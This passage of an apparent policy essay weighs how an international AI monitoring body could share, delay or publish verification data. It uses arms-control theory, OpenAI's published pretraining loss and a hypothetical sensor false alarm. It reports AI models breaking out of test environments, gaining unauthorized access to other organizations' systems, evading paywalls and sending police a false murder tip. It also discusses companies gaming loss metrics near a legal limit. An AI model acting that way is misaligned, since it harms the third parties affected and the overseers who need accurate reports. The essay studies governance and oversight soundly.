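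| Chance of detection | Value to B of cheating (honesty is worth 20) | Value to A of breaking the deal if monitoring exposes few secrets (keeping it is worth 10) | Value to A of breaking the deal if monitoring exposes many secrets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 24 | 6 | 10 |
| 75% | 20 | 9 | 15 |
| 80% | 19.2 | 9.6 | 16 |
| 90% | 17.6 | 10.8 | 18 |

If monitoring exposes few secrets, any detection rate between 75% and about 83% keeps both countries to the deal. If it exposes many, A's temptation already reaches 10 points at a detection rate of 50%, where B still gains by cheating. No detection rate then keeps both countries to the deal, so it fails even though both would have been better off with it.

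Coe and Vaynman find the same problem in three different periods. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors, because it believed the United States would use the inspections to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which spies could count, but not armies or air forces. During the Cold War, the first round of talks on intermediate-range missiles failed, and the second succeeded once both governments saw less danger in inspections.

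A government that just wants to keep its weapons can also claim to fear spying, so the historical evidence is open to some doubt. But the theory suits a race between AI powers, since Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that the main results hold when both sides can arm. The trade-off also need not be permanent. In a later book, Vaynman argues that political change at home, such as a new leader, can make governments willing to risk agreements they had avoided, including some with intensive verification.

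### How the theory applies to AI

The trade-off should be harshest when the banned item is small, quick to make and easy to mistake for something civilian, and when it sits beside other secrets. Coe and Vaynman expected the first three traits to make cyber weapons harder to limit than warships. AI models are more like cyber weapons. The same chips can train a new model or run an old one, and the building that houses them may also hold a company's methods, its customers' data and perhaps some military work.

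A further difficulty, according to Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023), is that governments want to restrain a technology's military uses without losing the civilian ones. Most of the AI business is civilian. But Coe and Vaynman think inspections are less dangerous for a country with a free press, where civilian firms own the sites. That description fits the United States better than China.

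Their model has only two countries and does not deal with publication, but it is easy to extend. If A already receives B's records, A learns nothing new when they are published, and its chance of detecting a violation stays about the same. But all of B's other rivals, including competing companies and governments outside the agreement, can then use whatever the records expose. B takes on more risk for the same amount of monitoring, and might refuse an agreement it would have accepted with a closed archive. This is the strongest argument for secrecy because it doesn't depend on anyone misreading the data.

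This argument depends on an assumption in Coe and Vaynman's model that monitoring can miss a violation but never reports one that did not happen. Real instruments raise false alarms, and nobody can yet tell whether the tremor near Lop Nur was one. When a reading may be wrong, outside analysts can clear an innocent country or notice something that A's analysts overlooked, so publication can improve monitoring. The argument also does not apply to facts that commercial satellites already reveal, such as the size of a large building.

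### What governments and companies share in confidence

A government that learns of a violation from a spy or an intercepted call may keep quiet, because disclosing what it knows could reveal how it found out. *The Disclosure Dilemma* (Carnegie and Carson, 2019) argues that an international organization can solve this problem if it keeps secrets well. The government passes on its tip, and the organization checks and acts on it without naming the source.

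Carnegie and Carson draw on new data on intelligence disclosures and on all known cases of nuclear proliferation. They found that when the IAEA became better at protecting intelligence, governments shared more of it and the number of undeclared nuclear facilities fell. The agency also gained wider inspection powers in the 1990s, so confidentiality may not fully explain the decline. But it is hard to see how the IAEA could have used those powers well without tips about where to look.

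Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, also considers this sharing essential but risky for both sides. The risk to an organization is that its best-informed members will steer it. Carnegie and Carson found that governments that supply intelligence gain some quiet leverage. An AI monitoring body would probably get most of its tips from the United States and China, which would already dominate its council under the draft treaty. It could easily end up inspecting mainly the places one of them wanted inspected.

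Carnegie and Carson's *Secrets in Global Governance* extends the same reasoning to companies' commercially sensitive information. A company that suspects a competitor of a forbidden training run might have to reveal its own methods to explain why. A company reporting its own mistakes also has to consider the legal risk. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), California's attorney general sued OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, in November, alleging that it had lost control of AI agents at least 80 times in testing. If every report to the monitoring body became public immediately, companies would write shorter reports and have lawyers check more of them.

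Publicity can also weaken the rules. Carnegie and Carson, in *The Spotlight's Harsh Glare*, argue that exposing violations shows other governments how common cheating is and makes the violators look more threatening. If an AI monitoring body announced that a fifth of its members were hiding chips, some of the honest members might start hiding them too. But secrecy is also risky, because if a violation the body concealed later leaks, nobody has much reason to believe its next assurance that members are complying.

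This is a good reason to keep tips and their sources secret, perhaps for decades, but a weaker reason to withhold readings from the organization's own instruments.

### What outsiders can add

Outsiders can find mistakes that insiders miss, as two recent cases show. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, that disclosure led Anthropic to search its own records, where it found three cases in which its model, Claude, had gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems.

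The search covered about 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did) but missed some it should have included. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), staff noticed the gap in August while assembling transcripts to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They then found a fourth case, from January. A much larger search of roughly 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

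The first of these discoveries supports publication, because Anthropic acted on a competitor's public statement. The second supports only outside checking, because the transcripts were for METR, not the public. No outsider spotted the error in either case. Preparing records for someone else was enough to make Anthropic's staff look more carefully, and a monitoring body could get that benefit without publishing much.

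Openness may matter more for trust. If the data were public, a small country with no AI laboratories could ask a university to interpret them, or at least compare what several foreign experts had written. The country would still have no analysts of its own, and its newspapers might prefer the most alarming interpretation, but it would not have to rely on a single interpretation.

Publication would also make selective accusations harder, though it would not stop an accuser who relied on secret intelligence, and a bigger archive would offer more odd readings to pick from. A narrower rule might work better, under which the body releases a measurement and the surrounding ones whenever a government publicly cites it. If the CTBTO had had such a rule in February 2026, seismologists could have examined the Makanchi recording on the day an American official described it.

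### OpenAI publishes its training record

The best current test of open data about AI development comes from a company, not an international organization. On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published a record of its models' *pretraining loss*. Pretraining is the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text, and the loss measures how badly it predicts text it has not seen. *Perplexity* is the same measurement on another scale, where 2 means that the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely continuations.

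OpenAI tests its models on its own computer code, which it keeps out of the training data. Their loss on this code is the logarithm of perplexity. It was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, released in 2022, and about 0.76 when models began to solve open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, perplexity fell from 2.7 to 2.1.

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) proposed the measure as a basis for shared safety standards. Developers would agree on limits and cross each one only after they had become better at monitoring AI behaviour. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, admitted that the figures would show competitors where the company stood, but thought the need for common standards was more urgent.

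Two days later, METR published an analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), which fitted two straight lines to the figures. The loss had fallen by 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. A government trying to pace AI development would very much want to know about this acceleration, which the public had not been able to see before.

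Readers immediately disagreed about what the figures meant. In *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong comment, gw (2026) argued that public information already explained most of the jump. OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and then two years of ordinary research produced gains all at once. On this reading, the line is steep because progress had been delayed, so its slope is weak evidence of how fast progress will continue. gw thought METR should have discussed this explanation, and feared that many people would look only at the chart.

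There were also doubts about the measurement. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that scores depend on how a model divides text into pieces, which OpenAI changed between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. OpenAI also acknowledges that its test set is small. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the curve's shape might be an artefact, though the blog's author doubts it. METR added a possible complication on 5 December. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), two broader measures of AI capability show no such break, perhaps because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

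Publication also led to new research that anyone designing a treaty limit would need to know about. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, Ivanov took eight days to test Pachocki's idea on models that anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, capability still rose 52% as fast as at the open-weight frontier (range 35% to 75%). If the leading companies' models behave similarly, which Ivanov calls far from certain, a limit on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress.

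Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which welcomed the disclosure and published the company's own curve. But Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Kaplan also argued that using it as a measure would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards successful answers. According to the Rupture Brief, Kaplan warned that this path may be more dangerous.

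The figures support at least the first objection. Three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, o1 and o3, have roughly the same loss, but their capability scores differ. Anthropic's capability index gives GPT-4o 127 and o1 142.5, and *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives o3 149. A limit based on loss alone would treat all three as equal.

Companies usually cheat on benchmarks to make the models they sell look better, but a company approaching a legal limit would probably want its model to look worse at prediction. It could choose unusually difficult test code or leave similar code out of the training data. Each company now tests on its own private code, so outsiders cannot spot such a trick or compare companies.

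Kaplan's post mentions evaluators placed inside companies, independent testers and scrutiny by regulators as partial remedies. A monitoring body could also write one test for all developers, keep it secret so that they could not prepare for it, and publish the scores.

The exchange suggests that some figures about training are safe enough to publish, but it was voluntary. OpenAI chose the measure, the test and the timing, and it could stop publishing at any time. Nothing obliges a company to reveal a figure that makes it look dishonest. The exchange provides almost no evidence about whether governments would allow a treaty body to publish records that companies had to hand over.

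### Telling people when something goes wrong

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia's police a false tip about an unsolved murder. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the model's task was to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* reports that Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October, 81 days later.

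The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the bogus tip unacceptable, and *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) also stresses the months of silence. The tip was marked as spam, so it probably misled nobody, but a homicide detective could have spent days on it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, describes four kinds of behaviour, including exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and getting around restrictions on data that required a fee or an access token. The company briefed the White House and notified each government agency involved. It did not name the organizations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

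Withholding the names was reasonable, since publishing them early could have invited attacks. That reason does not justify failing to tell the affected organization. An AI monitoring body would need separate deadlines for informing the organization and the public. The organization would hear first, and the public would get a fuller account once the organization had repaired the weakness.

Deadlines solve only part of the problem. A rule requiring companies to report an incident within 72 hours of discovering it would shorten the delay by more than two months if a company discovered the false tip in July, but by almost nothing if it discovered the tip in early October. The police complained about slow detection as well as slow reporting, so the rule would also have to require companies to search their records regularly. The rule should also be in place before an emergency, unlike the arrangement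 the CTBTO and the IAEA made after Fukushima.

### Ways to release part of the data

The simplest compromise between full publication and full secrecy is to publish records after a delay, with a different period for each type. A register of chips may be harmless after a few years, while the weights of a dangerous model may never be safe to publish. AI methods become outdated quickly, so short delays are easier to justify than they would be for weapon designs. But data that people need as a warning is much less useful if it arrives late. With a one-year delay, the public could not have seen the first signs of OpenAI's February 2026 acceleration until February 2027.

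The body could also publish totals, such as the computation used for training in each country every quarter. This is safe when many companies contribute. If only three do, any two can pool their figures and subtract them from the total to get the third's. A company that knows it accounts for most of the total can also learn a good deal about the others on its own.

Removing names has a similar weakness. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes a chart with some unnamed models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) compared their dates and scores with those of public models and soon guessed which family one of them belonged to. The guess may be wrong, but a competitor with better information could guess more accurately.

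METR's assessment is also the closest thing to secure research access in the AI industry. METR examined confidential evidence about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR kept the right to disclose that evidence had been removed and to say whether its conclusions depended on it. It listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

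This arrangement is better than a bare verdict, because readers know how much they have to take on trust. The CTBTO's vDEC rules provide for no such statement. Its weakness is that the company under examination decided what to remove. An international body could give that decision to a panel that hears the company's reasons but can overrule it. It could also let several research groups examine the same records, so that the conclusions would not depend on one group's judgement. dprkay drew new trend lines on METR's chart and preferred a somewhat different explanation, but did not have the redacted evidence to test it.

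Governments could agree in advance on a short list of emergencies that the monitoring body must make public, such as a stolen model or an AI system that has escaped its developer's control. The rule should require the body to say what happened, when, and what people should do. Staff would then not have to negotiate with the country concerned while the danger grew. They would still have to decide whether an event qualified, and a government could dispute their decision, so the rule needs a deadline after which the decision stands.

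Publishing error rates may bring the most benefit for the least risk. Suppose the body monitors 1,000 data centres, of which five are secretly training forbidden models. Its sensors catch 80% of violators and wrongly flag 2% of innocent sites. They will flag four violators and about 20 innocent sites, so only one alarm in six is real. A journalist who knows this will report an alarm differently from one who has heard only that the sensors are "80% accurate".

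The body could estimate its error rates by asking cooperative companies to carry out permitted training runs at unannounced times and counting how many its sensors detected. It should publish an overall figure and keep the results for individual sites secret, because a list of weak spots would help cheats. The estimate would cover only the kinds of cheating the testers had thought of, so the true detection rate would probably be lower.

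### An invented anomaly at four levels of access

Consider a hypothetical case. A company in a medium-sized member country declares a data centre with 20,000 chips that run an existing model for customers. For six nights, the monitoring body's sensors record heavy traffic between the chips, which usually means training. The company says, truthfully, that it was only repairing its storage. Since a software update, the sensors have been counting some messages twice, so the recorded traffic is 130% of what the cables can carry.

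| Who can see the readings | What happens | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| The body's staff and the two most powerful governments | One of the two tells reporters that international sensors caught a violation. The host country cannot get the readings to defend its company. Staff find the fault after three months. | An innocent company loses customers, and other countries stop trusting the body. |
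| All member governments | The host country's engineers notice the impossible figure within a week. Several governments suspect them of protecting a national company and follow their allies instead. | The dispute continues, but the accused can answer with evidence. |
| All member governments and approved researchers | Two research groups compare the site with 40 others and find the same fault wherever the body installed the update. They publish the finding and a corrected error rate after five weeks. | The answer comes slowly, and the public has to trust the researchers. |
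| Everyone, on the following day | A student notices the impossible figure within hours. Competitors use the traffic to estimate the size of the company's model and its busiest times. | The company is clear almost at once, but other owners now resist having sensors. |

Approved research access works best here if a five-week wait is acceptable. If the company really were training a forbidden model, five weeks would be too long, because the training might be over by then. Governments would need the readings immediately, and if all the readings were published, the next violator would learn which patterns to avoid.

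The body could shorten the wait without opening its archive if its rules let staff publish the few figures on which an accusation depends. The student could still find the mistake on the first day, because that takes only two numbers, the recorded traffic and the capacity of the cables. Neither reveals much about the company's model.
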